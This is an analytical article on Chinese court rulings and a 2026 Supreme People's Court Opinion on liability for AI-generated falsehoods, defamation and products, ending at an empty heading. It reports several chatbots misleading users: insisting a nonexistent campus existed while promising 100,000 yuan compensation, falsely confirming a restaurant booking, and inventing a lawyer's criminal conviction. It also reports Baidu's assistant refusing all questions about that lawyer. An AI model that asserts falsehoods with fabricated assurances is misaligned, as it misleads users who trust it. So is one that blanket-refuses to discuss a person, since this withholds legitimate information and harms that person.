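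The distinction also leaves much of the harm unaddressed. A blogger who runs several restaurant-review accounts told China Youth Daily that he no longer writes his own posts. He gives an AI tool the merchant's information about its food and decor, and the tool returns a review that describes tastes and feelings. He has not visited the restaurants, and he earns money when readers buy meal deals through his posts. If he uses a general chatbot, the Hangzhou ruling gives its developer little reason to stop him.

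A single-purpose rule is still useful because it reaches the companies that make deception easiest without exposing every general writing tool to lawsuits from platforms. It is harder to apply to a general product with one bad feature, such as a chatbot with a "write me a five-star review" button that works much like the one in Hangzhou. It would make sense for a court to assess that feature separately, since the developer could remove it without harming the rest of the product.

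When an AI tool is general-purpose, claimants can sue the business that used it. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court publicised a "typical case" from the Xinwu District People's Court in Wuxi. A software company had used AI to write tens of thousands of articles about inventory software, with its competitors' product names in titles such as "How good is software A?". People who searched for a competitor landed on the company's own website. The district court found unfair competition and ordered the company to pay one of those competitors 3,000 yuan, according to the state broadcaster's *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权* (2026). The maker of the AI played no part in the reported case.

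### The person who publishes

Individuals who publish AI text are also responsible for it. In March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court publicised a ruling against a person who had posted an AI-scripted video about a livestreaming host's death. The video claimed that the host had used pills and alcohol to keep going, had broadcast for 15 hours a day, and had passed off antidepressants as throat lozenges. It also claimed that a doctor had told the host to rest while the host's team pressed for more broadcasts. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation and asked for an apology and 30,000 yuan.

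The defendant blamed the AI and submitted a screen recording showing how it had written the script. The first prompt asked for a script about the host's illness and death that would encourage people to look after their health. The defendant then asked for material from news reports to be added. The AI searched several platforms and revised the script, which the defendant recorded and posted unchanged. The defendant argued that the claims therefore had a basis in published information.

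According to its summary of the case, the Beijing Internet Court held that someone who uses generative AI to make and publish a video must carry out the necessary checks on its content. The defendant had not named any sources or checked their reliability, and could not prove the claims about the working hours and the doctor's advice. Viewers took the "team" to be the agency and criticised it in the comments. The court ordered a public apology and some compensation, but the summary does not give the amount. The ruling is final.

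People who use AI have the same duty as anyone who repeats a rumour. The court did not need to establish whether the AI had invented the claims or found them in real articles. An ordinary user could hardly have verified what a doctor had told a stranger who had since died, but could have left it out. The judge, Wu Jiao, said that people who use or publish AI content cannot use its origin as an excuse for not checking it.

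China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the defendant had also failed to label the content as AI-generated, which the court's summary does not mention. A label would probably not have changed the result, because viewers who know that AI wrote a script may still believe what it says about a real person. The fake celebrity advertisements that 央视网 investigated carried AI labels, and the product in one of them had sold more than 16,000 units.

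Another defendant lost a similar case after publishing AI-written falsehoods about the actress Yang Mi's love life. In 猛犸新闻's *律师：AI造谣杨幂恋情已违法 侵权者不能甩锅AI* (2026), a lawyer quotes the judgment as placing a basic duty on the publisher to check that content is true. The defendant posted handwritten and video apologies and paid the compensation in full. The report does not name the court.

Suing the publisher works well when one identifiable person has posted one harmful video, but less well when thousands of people do the same thing, as iQIYI found with Douyin's uploaders. Generative AI, which had 602 million users in China by December 2025, could create the same difficulty. In the livestreaming case, the chatbot added unverified medical details about a real person to a health promotion script the user had requested. The court's summary mentions only the user as a defendant, so the judges did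 not have to decide whether the company behind the chatbot should share responsibility.

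## Liang v. an AI company: is a developer liable for a chatbot's false answer?

The person who posted an AI-written script about a dead livestreaming host was held responsible for its falsehoods, and nobody sued the chatbot's developer. In Liang v. an AI company, a user sued a chatbot's developer over a false answer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. The Chinese press reported this as the country's first ruling on an AI hallucination, meaning false output that an AI system presents as fact. A few months later, an appeal court in Nanjing held the search company Baidu liable for an AI answer that falsely attributed a criminal record to a practising lawyer. People's Court Daily, the court system's newspaper, discussed the two cases together in *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), its article on the making of the 2026 Opinion.

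### The wrong campus and the "promise"

In March 2025, Liang registered with the app, a general-purpose chatbot that ran on the company's own large language model, and accepted its user agreement. On 29 June 2025, in the season when Chinese school-leavers apply to university, he asked it about a vocational college in Yunnan, and it gave him false information about a campus. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the campus did not exist, whereas Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes a wrong address. The fullest account, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* by People's Court Daily writers Song and Wu (2026), supports Sixth Tone and records that when Liang objected, the app replied that the college really did have this campus.

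The app also told Liang that he would receive 100,000 yuan (US$14,400) if its information was wrong. Liang then pasted in admissions details from the college's website. The app's next reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did so on 25 July 2025, asking for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed Liang's claim in December 2025, though Ivy Liang dates the dismissal to January 2026, when newspapers began covering it. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives the December date and cites a notice of 29 December in which the court announced that the judgment had taken effect. Parties have 15 days to appeal against a first-instance judgment, so the court must have delivered this one by about the middle of December.

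The court had not published the full judgment by February 2026. Its reasoning is known from that notice, press reports and comments by Judge Xiao, who heads the court's cross-border trade division. In June 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised the case again with a list of five holdings. *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决：承诺无效* (黎, 2026) reproduces the list.

### Why the promise did not bind the company

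Under Chinese law, only people, companies and other organisations can make a legally binding declaration. The court held that an AI system is none of these and cannot be a company's agent, representative or messenger either. But a company can still be bound through a machine, just as the owner of a vending machine has to supply the drink, so the court also asked whether the company had made the promise through the app.

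The court found that the company had not used the model to set or convey any offer of compensation, and had never indicated that it would be bound by whatever the model generated. It added that, given social attitudes and business custom, a user cannot yet reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

These findings matter more than the point about legal personality, and they depend on facts that vary between services. An online shop's automatic order confirmation binds the shop because the shop set up the system that sends it. A hotel that uses a chatbot to quote prices on its booking page is closer to the shop than to Liang's developer. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds.

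A case from Zhenjiang in Jiangsu province is harder. In May 2026 a customer there asked an AI app to book a restaurant table. According to Legal Daily's *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (2026), the app confirmed the booking, including the arrival time and party size, with instructions to mention the app at the door. The restaurant did not accept bookings through the app, and the app could not contact restaurants. This customer's reliance was much more reasonable than Liang's would have been, because people book tables on their phones every day but don't expect a search tool to hand out 100,000 yuan.

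When the newspaper's reporter later tried the same app, it replied that it could not make bookings but could explain how to make them. The provider could evidently stop this kind of false promise once it knew about it. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper that a platform cannot use hallucination as a defense if it led users to rely on it unreasonably.

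### Service or product

The court next had to choose between fault liability and the no-fault liability that a producer bears for a defective product. It chose fault, because China's interim measures on generative AI call such systems services, and it gave four supporting reasons:

- A chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable standard for checking its quality.
- Information is not usually highly dangerous in itself.
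- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model generates.
- No-fault liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

Judge Xiao added that each output is a unique response that nobody can fully reproduce, unlike a manufactured product with fixed functions and known risks.

The classification did not decide Liang's case, because he would still have had to prove damage under product liability and he had no evidence of any. The court went further than it needed to, presumably because it expected other judges to look to the case for guidance. Cheng Xiao, a Tsinghua University law professor who commented on the ruling, says scholars strongly disagree about whether liability for generative AI should require fault.

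The reason about quality checks is the easiest to dispute. A light bulb maker can test a sample to measure how many fail without knowing which bulbs will fail later, and testers can measure a chatbot's false answers in the same way. 浙江法治报 (2026) cites a Tsinghua University report from February 2025 in which several popular models gave false answers in more than 19% of factual tests. A standard for acceptable error rates is therefore possible, although someone would have to choose the test questions, and people ask a general chatbot about everything.

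The other reasons fit some systems much better than others. Liang could check the answer on the college's website, but a parent who asks how much of a medicine to give a small child often has no way to check, and a wrong answer can be as dangerous as a faulty appliance. A traditional argument for product liability is that buyers cannot inspect what they buy, and it applies equally to answers that users cannot judge.

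The service label can still be right, because the law holds some services to a high standard. Chinese patients who sue a hospital over a doctor's mistake generally have to prove fault too, and courts expect a great deal of doctors. The user's inability to check an answer could therefore raise the provider's duty of care even if the chatbot is a service. The label matters most when a provider has done everything a court could reasonably ask and the answer still injures someone. The injured person bears that loss under fault liability, while the producer usually bears it under product liability.

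Software inside a physical device may count as a product. Lawyers interviewed by 浙江法治报 stressed that Liang had used a general app, not a robot with AI software or a more accurate industry-specific tool. A dosing program built into an infusion pump, for example, has a specific purpose and a quality standard, so the court's reasoning about purpose and quality checks would not apply to it.

### Three levels of care

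After choosing fault liability, the court had to decide what care a developer must take. It described the duty of care as one that changes with the technology, and it distinguished between kinds of output.

| What is at stake | What the court expects | Liang's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, harmful or illegal content | Strict review | Not in issue, as the campus information was only inaccurate |
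| Users' trust in the answers | Conspicuous notice that the AI may be wrong, with specific warnings on serious matters | Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen |
| Accuracy of ordinary answers | Technical measures that are common in the industry | Retrieval-augmented generation and other safeguards |
| Health care, counselling or emotional companionship | Higher technical requirements and special safety protections | Not in issue for a general app |

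In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them. The court also considered that the company had completed the security assessment and filing that the state requires for its model.

Cheng reads the duty on illegal content as a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates any. For accuracy, he thinks a provider only has to make a proper effort. If he is right, a company with the best filters available would still be liable for a single illegal answer that got past them, which would in effect be no-fault liability for the category of output that regulators care about most.

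The interim measures support the lighter duty on accuracy because they require providers to take effective steps to make content more accurate, but do not require the content to be true. The court considered the company technically unable to check every answer before it appeared, given the number and range of questions a general chatbot receives.

### A warning on every answer

The app displayed a notice that its content was for reference only and that users should check it carefully. This is fair advice, and Liang followed it. But because the same notice appears with every answer, right or wrong, it doesn't help users tell which answers need checking. People also stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly.

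The chatbot's replies also undercut the notice in Liang's conversation by insisting that the campus existed and backing this with an offer of compensation. A user who sees a small, permanent caution beneath a confident, repeated assurance has a reason to believe the assurance. The published accounts of the ruling do not address this conflict. The company could have reduced it at little expense by blocking offers of compensation, as the booking app later blocked false reservations, or by making the model search again when a user disputes a fact.

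The court did require more specific warnings in some situations. Song and Wu describe these as situations involving major interests, while CTILS describes them as professional questions about personal or property safety. The difference could matter in a case like this one, because choosing a university is a major interest for most families but hardly concerns their safety.

### Does the standard reward average practice?

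According to CTILS, the court expects a general service to reach the market's average level of reliability. To apply this test, judges only have to compare the defendant with its competitors, and small companies know what they have to do. The standard also rises as the industry improves. Judge Xiao regards this flexibility as the main advantage of fault liability.

The drawback is that a company gains no legal protection from being better than its rivals. Suppose most chatbots search for sources before they answer, which cuts their wrong answers from 20 in 100 to 10, and one company adds a second check that cuts them to 5. A competitor that does not search at all is at fault, but one that searches and omits the second check is not, even though it could halve its errors. The law requires the second check only after most of the industry has adopted it for other reasons, such as winning customers.

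Some scholars want a stricter test for dangerous subjects. Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) summarises proposals that platforms should use the industry's best feasible technology against hallucinations that infringe people's rights. Platforms would have to use authoritative databases or confirm the information in several sources for answers about crime, while simpler checks could be enough for answers about entertainment or daily life. This would be less burdensome than holding every answer to the highest standard, and it would focus effort on the answers that do the most damage when they are false.

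A further weakness is that a company can have a safeguard that fails when needed. The correct information about the college was on a public website, and the developer used retrieval-augmented generation, yet the app gave a false answer and repeated it. The search may not have run, it may have found the wrong page, or the model may not have used the results. It might have been possible to tell which from the company's logs. In iQIYI's suit against ByteDance, the Haidian court asked whether the platform's measures had actually stopped the infringement. The Hangzhou court seems to have been satisfied that the developer's measures existed and were in common use.

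### Medical and legal questions

The court holds services that extend into health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship to the higher standard because of the risk to life and mental health. Its list does not include legal or financial advice, though the duty to warn about property safety would cover some of it. A wrong answer about an appeal deadline can cause someone to lose a home, and a person without a lawyer may be as unable to check that answer as a patient is to check a diagnosis. A court that follows this reasoning and does not treat the list as complete could well extend the higher standard to legal advice.

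General chatbots also answer medical questions, and the ruling leaves open when that counts as extending into health care. If the test were how a company describes its app, a company could easily avoid the higher standard by calling its product a general assistant. In the case about the fake-review tool, the Hangzhou courts examined the tool's menus and functions and what users did with them. A court taking the same approach here would check whether the app has a health section, suggests medical questions or keeps a record of symptoms.

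An injured patient would also start from a stronger legal position than Liang, because the Civil Code directly protects the rights to life and health. Liang complained of a missed chance to apply and the costs of checking the information and enforcing his rights. These were pure economic losses, meaning losses without injury to his body, property or reputation. The court held that such a loss does not by itself make the defendant's conduct unlawful, so liability depended on whether the company had breached a duty of care. The patient would still have to prove fault, and a court could reduce the damages if the patient had ignored a clear warning.

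CTILS notes that the court emphasised the absence of actual harm, and that the precautions owed to children, old people or mentally vulnerable users who are harmed remain an open question.

### No evidence of harm

Liang offered no evidence that he had missed an application or lost money. The court also found no causal link, because the false information had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. Either finding would have been enough to dismiss the claim.

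This part of the ruling is sound on the facts, but many users with better cases will lose under the same rule. Users who check an answer, as Liang did, discover the mistake in time and suffer little harm. If they do not check, they may suffer a serious loss, but the company can reply that it told everyone to check. They can then win only by showing that the warning was inadequate or the technology below standard, and the company holds the evidence about the technology. Liang's developer did submit evidence of its safeguards, and courts could reasonably expect the same from any provider whose defence is that it was careful.

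### The lawyer with a conviction he never had

Li Xiaoliang is a lawyer in Nanjing who regularly searches for his own name. According to the judgment, as reported in Red Star News's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), Baidu's search box in September 2024 suggested questions about whether he had been sentenced and when he would be released. On 30 September he searched for the length of "lawyer Li Xiaoliang"'s sentence. Baidu's "AI smart answer" said he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, and a photograph of Li in his lawyer's robe appeared beside the text.

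People's Court Daily's account, *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), describes the sentence as an AI invention not based on any real judgment. Baidu, however, told the appeal court that its model had trouble telling people with the same name apart and had matched the lawyer's public photograph to a source about a namesake. A screenshot shows, under the answer, a link to a page whose title refers to a criminal judgment against a Li Xiaoliang in an explosion case.

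An invented crime is hard to predict and so hard to prevent, but search results are known to mix up people who share a common name. Baidu could have withheld the photograph unless the source clearly concerned the same man. Its system also answered correctly when Li searched for how long he had been out of prison, replying that he was still practising and that it had found nothing about any imprisonment.

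Li sued in the Nanjing Jiangbei New Area People's Court, an ordinary court. He wanted Baidu to delete the false statements and pay him more than 450,000 yuan. According to Legal Daily, he also wanted it to display an apology at the top of its home page for eight months. Baidu replied that hallucinations were unforeseeable at that stage of the technology. It also said that the answer depended on the user's wording, and that "how many years" had counted for more than "lawyer". Li answered that he would hardly search for his own criminal sentence unprompted, and that he had clicked on a phrase Baidu recommended.

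The court held that Baidu had infringed Li's reputation and ordered a written apology. It did not order deletion because Baidu had already removed the answer, and it awarded no money because Li had not proved any loss. It also found no infringement in the search suggestions. That is a little hard to reconcile with Li's account of how he reached the answer, since a suggestion about his prison term gave readers a reason to ask. But a suggestion only raises a question, while the AI answer presented a conviction as fact. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court dismissed Baidu's appeal by early May 2026.

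### Which difference decided it

Neither Li nor Liang proved any financial loss, but the law on reputation made up for this in Li's case. The Nanjing courts reasoned that a public answer calling a lawyer a convicted criminal, with his photograph attached, necessarily lowers his standing. Liang had no comparable right, so without a financial loss there was no harm for a court to remedy.

Notice probably mattered less than People's Court Daily's account suggests. In that account, Li found the false answer, sent a lawyer's letter and an email, and got no response. But according to the judgment as reported by Red Star News, the letter was dated 27 September, three days before the answer about the explosion. Li was then complaining about what Baidu was already displaying about him. Baidu replied to his complaints, but according to Li the material kept coming back. The letter therefore warned Baidu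 that its search pages linked a named lawyer with crime, but it could not have identified the later answer. The courts' published reasons do not depend on notice. They concentrate on what Baidu did when it combined text and photograph and showed the result to the public.

The courts called this "content output", as distinct from a traditional search engine's gathering of information. They held that a company that actively processes and publishes information has a higher duty to review content and guard against risk. Xu Minchuan, an associate professor of law at Southeast University, told Legal Daily that the safe harbour for platforms does not apply to a company that has created a new falsehood. State television reported that Article 7 of the 2026 Opinion has since tied liability to the provider's response to a notice, so a future claimant in Li's position would put more emphasis on the letter.

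"Content output" alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because Liang's chatbot also composed its answer. Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) suggests that the provider's duty depends on how much control it has and how deeply it processes the information. Yet the Hangzhou court thought a provider has too little control over a chatbot's answers to review them all, while the Nanjing courts thought Baidu had enough control to be held responsible for the answer at issue there.

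The best way to reconcile them is to look at the subject of the answer. Nobody can check every statement a chatbot makes about colleges, but claims that a named private individual has committed a crime are a small, recognisable category. Software can detect them from a name and a few words such as "sentenced" and "defendant", then withhold them unless a reliable source confirms them. Xu similarly argues that a provider should foresee problems with criminal records, privacy and reputation, and should build filters, fact checks and quick correction for them.

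The interim measures also support this. They require providers to improve accuracy, but they prohibit outright any infringement of people's reputation. A chatbot may name the wrong campus despite its provider's honest effort to be accurate, but inventing a criminal conviction violates the prohibition.

The victim's position also differed. Liang had accepted a user agreement and could protect himself by reading the notice on his screen, but a person described in a false answer has usually agreed to nothing. Li did the search himself, but the harm he complained of came from what other people might read. A notice advising readers to check the answer does little for a lawyer if a potential client chooses someone else, which is a good reason to give warnings less weight when the victim is a third party. The courts still did not need to identify a client who had been deterred. In Walters v. OpenAI,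 by contrast, a Georgia judge dismissed a radio host's claim after finding neither negligence nor actual malice, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

### An apology, and then silence

Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University, praised the Nanjing ruling for leaving AI companies room to make mistakes and improve. The appeal court considered that the technology had been at an early stage and that Baidu had corrected the problem. The result looks lenient beside a ruling from the Binjiang District People's Court in Hangzhou, which Workers' Daily also reports. Baidu paid Li nothing, but the Hangzhou court made a blogger with far less ability to check facts pay 30,000 yuan for publishing an AI-written article that falsely presented an unrelated business as an important subsidiary of a well-known company.

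Xu Wei's *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025) argues for low awards because a provider is normally only negligent and a false answer in one person's chat reaches few people. Xu would also usually refuse damages for mental distress. His argument applies better to private conversations than to search engines, where anyone who types the same words may see the same claim.

Xu Wei also thinks that apologies do not suit generative AI. He proposes that the provider send a correction to the users who saw the false content, or publish corrections on a dedicated page. This would have served Li better than the written apology he received, which does not reach anyone who read about the explosion and believed it. Only Baidu could know who those readers were.

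The appeal judgment gave Baidu ten days to apologise, but Li received the apology only after he applied to the court for enforcement. He announced it on 22 September 2026. Baidu wrote that hallucinations had been hard to avoid anywhere in the world at the time. It has also asked for a retrial. Given how hard it has resisted, Baidu is probably more concerned about claims that other people might bring than about the apology itself.

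By then Baidu's AI assistant had stopped answering questions about Li. When Red Star News asked it who lawyer Li Xiaoliang was, it replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, though it still answered questions about other lawyers. Refusing to discuss a person is the easiest way to avoid another false statement about them, and a company that is liable for what its AI states but not for what it leaves out has a strong incentive to do so. But the silence also harms Li, who depends on clients being able to find him, and affects everyone else who shares his name. He has said he may sue over it. A court would then have to decide whether blocking a name is a reasonable precaution or itself harms the person it was meant to protect.

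## The Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinion on AI disputes

By the summer of 2026, a Hangzhou court had excused one company for a chatbot's false answer, and two Nanjing courts had held Baidu responsible for another false answer. Judges elsewhere had no common rule for choosing between these approaches. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article Opinion on AI disputes, its first general set of rules on the subject. Under the Opinion, liability normally requires fault, the safe harbour extends to AI-generated content, and judges have ways to obtain evidence that only a developer holds.

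### A policy document with practical force

The 2026 Opinion is judicial policy, which ranks below a statute or a formal judicial interpretation. Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such a document creates no new law but guides courts in applying existing statutes. She adds that it carries considerable authority in practice. A judge who follows it must still base the judgment on the Civil Code or another statute.

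The court formed a drafting group in 2025. According to People's Court Daily, the group studied the questions judges had asked most often on the court system's question-and-answer platform, cases from the People's Court Case Database, and foreign laws and rulings. It also consulted lower courts, companies, scholars and government departments. *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) reported the project in April, when the court said judges had concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before.

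The court's adjudication committee, its highest judicial body, then reviewed the draft line by line. At its request, the drafters added protection against AI imitations of the dead and an article on crimes committed with AI. Shen Weixing, the Tsinghua scholar, told state television that the most heated argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold back the industry. Committee members, however, argued that judges should restrain companies' urge to profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

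### Fault and the precautions that count

Article 3 keeps fault liability as the default and leaves in place the statutory exceptions for personal data and defective products. According to People's Daily, the court wanted to avoid burdening the technology so heavily at an early stage that companies stop innovating.

The text of Article 3 lists what judges should weigh when they decide whether someone was at fault:

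- the setting in which people use the system, how autonomously it works, and how transparent it is
- the potential risks and how far their effects could spread
- what the developer or provider did to prevent infringement, and what was technically possible
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm

Under Article 2, courts should also distinguish general models from specialised ones and open-source models from closed ones, because they differ in how risk spreads and who can control it.

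Under Article 3's factor of technical possibility, a judge can consider whether a developer could have added a safeguard that its rivals omit. This could make the law stricter than the Hangzhou ruling on Liang's chatbot, which measured the developer against its competitors. But no factor has a fixed weight, so the judge doesn't have to find fault.

Judges could interpret other factors in opposite ways. One might expect more care from the provider of a highly autonomous system because nobody reviews its output, while another might excuse the provider because it has less control. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, welcomed the Opinion in Guangming Daily but said its standard for finding fault was still too hard to apply. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, wrote in Legal Daily that medical and financial AI services have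 a higher duty of care but are still liable only if they were at fault. His reading matches the Hangzhou court's treatment of health care.

### Sending a notice about a chatbot

Article 7 adapts the Civil Code's safe harbour to generative AI. A falsehood in a chatbot conversation has no web address to report, so the victim's notice needs only preliminary evidence of the infringement and their real identity. The provider must promptly take necessary measures, such as ceasing to generate the infringing content.

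Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, gave the practical reason in comments quoted by Beijing News. He said a model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. A provider cannot foresee every prompt or screen the large volume of answers, but it can act once someone reports a problem.

The drafting group also argued that infringement by generative AI closely resembles traditional online infringement. This is the weaker argument because it leaves out the difference between storing and composing content, which the Nanjing courts relied on.

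If a user maliciously gets the model to produce infringing content, the user is liable from the start. The provider becomes liable too if it receives a notice and fails to stop the content or block the prompts that produce it. Article 7 covers only personality rights such as reputation and privacy, so someone like Liang could not use it.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that an accountant named Chen was convicted of embezzlement. The table shows how the case would proceed under Article 7, with two possible outcomes.

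| Date | Event | Provider's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A potential client reads the false answer and hires someone else | No notice yet, so Article 7 does not make it liable |
| 10 March | Chen learns of the answer and sends a valid notice | It must act promptly |
| 12 March, first ending | The provider stops the chatbot from repeating the accusation | It has acted in time and owes no compensation under Article 7 |
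| 10 May, second ending | The provider has done nothing, and Chen lost another client in April | It is liable at least for the April loss |

Chen's notice should include proof of identity and a screenshot showing the question, the answer and the date. A certificate showing no criminal record would strengthen it. Chen should also save the exact wording of the question, because under the Opinion's evidence rules, judges assessing AI-generated material consider how the prompt was worded and whether repeated tests produce consistent results. Without that wording, the provider could try a slightly different question, get a harmless answer and dispute that the problem existed.

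The provider has to stop the accusation from recurring, so deleting one conversation would not be enough if the model could repeat the claim to other users. The provider could block answers that link Chen's name with crime, or allow them only when a reliable source supports them. Refusing to discuss Chen at all would also stop the accusation, but it would make Chen harder for clients to find, as happened to Li Xiaoliang.

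The user who asked an honest question is not liable to Chen unless they publish the answer without checking it. A user who deliberately prompted the chatbot to write a fake news story about Chen would be liable for the damage from 1 March, and the provider could also become liable by ignoring the notice.

Under Article 7, a provider therefore becomes liable when it has had notice long enough to act promptly but has not done so. The Opinion does not specify a number of days. A court would probably allow less time to correct a false criminal record than a minor error about someone's career, since the Civil Code bases necessary measures on the evidence and the type of service.

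It is less clear how much the provider owes in the second ending. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a platform that delays acting on a notice shares liability for the additional harm. The sentence in Article 7 on content that a model generates by itself refers only to "the damage caused", which a judge could read as including the loss of Chen's client on 1 March. Most judges would probably limit it to harm after the notice, because the drafters modelled the rule on Article 1195.

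### The harm before the notice

The main objection to Article 7 is that the first harm may go uncompensated. Chen lost a client on 1 March, but a provider that reacts quickly on 12 March owes nothing for that loss under this article. Many victims would never send a notice, because they do not see what a chatbot tells other people in private conversations. A provider that waits for complaints may therefore avoid paying for most of the damage.

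The court replied that the red-flag rule still applies. The adjudication committee said that companies cannot profit without taking responsibility, and that courts may use Article 1197 against providers that ignore obvious infringement. The Opinion has no separate article on this, but members of the drafting group confirmed the position in a published commentary on how to apply the Opinion.

Article 1197 applies to a provider that knows or should know that a user is infringing, but in Chen's case the user only asked a question. A court would have to extend the rule to the model's own errors, as the Opinion has done with Article 1195. Chen would also have to show that the danger was obvious, which would be easier if the provider's records showed that the model had repeatedly invented convictions for private individuals.

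Article 3 offers a more general answer. Article 7 makes a company liable if it ignores a notice, but does not exempt it from liability until it receives one. A judge could therefore find a provider at fault even before it receives a notice, for having no safeguard against false criminal accusations, which are a foreseeable error.

The official explanations give some support to a narrower reading. The heading of Article 7 urges caution in finding providers liable, and Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reports that a provider can avoid paying compensation by promptly deleting content after a notice. Under this reading, a company that took no precautions would be as safe from liability before the first complaint as one that took many. The broader reading better fits the committee's remarks and Article 3, which makes preventive measures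 part of the test for fault. It would also let courts reach the Nanjing result against Baidu, which did not depend on notice.

### Injunctions

Article 8 allows people to apply for an injunction without waiting for a trial. The applicant needs evidence that an infringement of personality rights is happening or about to happen and will cause damage that is hard to repair unless a court stops it. According to China Youth Daily's account of the press conference, Si Yanli, deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, gave the example of a person whose face was inserted into fake sexual material. A court can order the user to stop and the platform or AI provider to take measures.

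The Civil Code already allowed injunctions of this kind. Shen said the Opinion adds that courts should adapt the measures to the situation and go no further than necessary. In Chen's case, a judge might order the chatbot to stop repeating the accusation but would have little reason to suspend the whole service. An injunction would reduce later losses but would not compensate Chen for the client already lost.

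### Copied people, private facts and training data

Article 4 broadly follows the Beijing Internet Court's rulings on copied faces and voices. On voices, it covers a developer that trains on someone's speech without consent and produces an imitation by which that person can be identified. It does not specify who must recognise the voice, so the Beijing and Chengdu courts' disagreement on that point remains. Close relatives can sue over unauthorised digital versions of the dead.

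Under Article 5, someone may infringe another person's privacy by using AI to track and combine public material, such as a phone number and social media accounts, to uncover information that person had kept private.

Article 6 is more favourable to developers. They may generally train a model on personal information that is lawfully public, if they stay within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. They need consent if the processing would have a major effect on the person's rights. Judges consider how necessary the information is for the model, how sensitive it is, and what use the person could reasonably have expected. A company might train on a professor's published biography, for example, but would find it harder to justify using a patient's public post in a support group.

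### Cars and other AI products

The Opinion treats some AI systems as products, so their makers face no-fault liability if a defect causes harm. Sun explains that this category covers systems with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, which can directly injure people or damage property. Generative AI mainly produces information and normally falls under fault liability. An AI agent that deletes files or places orders on a user's computer fits neither category well, because it has no physical form but can cause a loss without anyone relying on what it wrote.

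To decide whether an AI product is defective, judges consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself, and how far the user can control it. User control and warnings can matter, as an earlier ruling on a car's automatic emergency braking shows. The system could not detect certain objects in certain situations, but the Taizhou Intermediate People's Court in Jiangsu found no defect because the manual had clearly warned of this (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026, in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*). A warning is a less convincing defence for a system that keeps learning, because the manual may no longer describe how it behaves.

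Most current lawsuits about automated vehicles involve driver assistance, in which a person remains in charge. If a defect in the car and the driver's fault together cause a crash, the injured person can claim against the driver, the manufacturer and the seller in the same case. The Opinion applies Article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which each party pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can work out the shares. For example, if a cyclist loses 300,000 yuan and the court puts 60% of the responsibility on the driver and 40% on the manufacturer, the driver owes 180,000 yuan and the manufacturer 120,000. If the driver cannot pay and insurance does not cover the driver's share, the cyclist bears that loss, because the manufacturer owes only its own share.

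Criminal law is stricter with drivers. Guiding cases from February 2026 establish that drivers remain fully responsible for driving safely after they switch on assisted driving, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). Under Article 20 of the Opinion, a driver who fits a device to fool the car's attention monitor and then causes a crash may also face prosecution. In either situation, the manufacturer may still owe a share of the compensation in a civil suit.

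State television reported that buyers can also sue manufacturers and sellers over false or misleading claims about a car's level of automation or performance. A carmaker that warns of a limitation in the manual but advertises "self-driving" might therefore defeat a defect claim but lose one over its marketing.

### Unfair prices and fake celebrities

Under the Opinion, a business that uses an algorithm to set unreasonably different prices or terms for the same goods or service is liable for the harm. Chinese users call this "killing regulars with big data", because platforms have allegedly charged loyal customers more than new ones. The word "unreasonable" leaves room for ordinary discounts, such as a lower first-order price visible to every new customer. A hidden surcharge based on a customer's past willingness to pay would be harder to defend. Sellers who use AI imitations of celebrities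 to defraud consumers may have to pay punitive damages.

### Copyright and control

Article 12 concerns AI-generated content that infringes copyright. Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, told reporters that nobody can escape responsibility just because AI made the content. Responsibility should match a party's control and its duty of care. Judges assess both by considering the technology and business model, each party's role in generating the content, who supplied the training data, the precautions taken, and the profits.

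These factors largely follow the reasoning in the Ultraman and Medusa cases but do not settle whether a company that rents another firm's image model infringes directly or only assists its users. A user who knew or should have known of an earlier work and generated something substantially similar is liable, unless an exception such as reasonable use applies.

The rule on proof is a larger change. A copyright owner who sues a developer or provider must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works, with scientific support if necessary. Li Jian justified this on the grounds that the technology is too complex and opaque for outsiders to obtain such evidence.

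### When a company withholds its records

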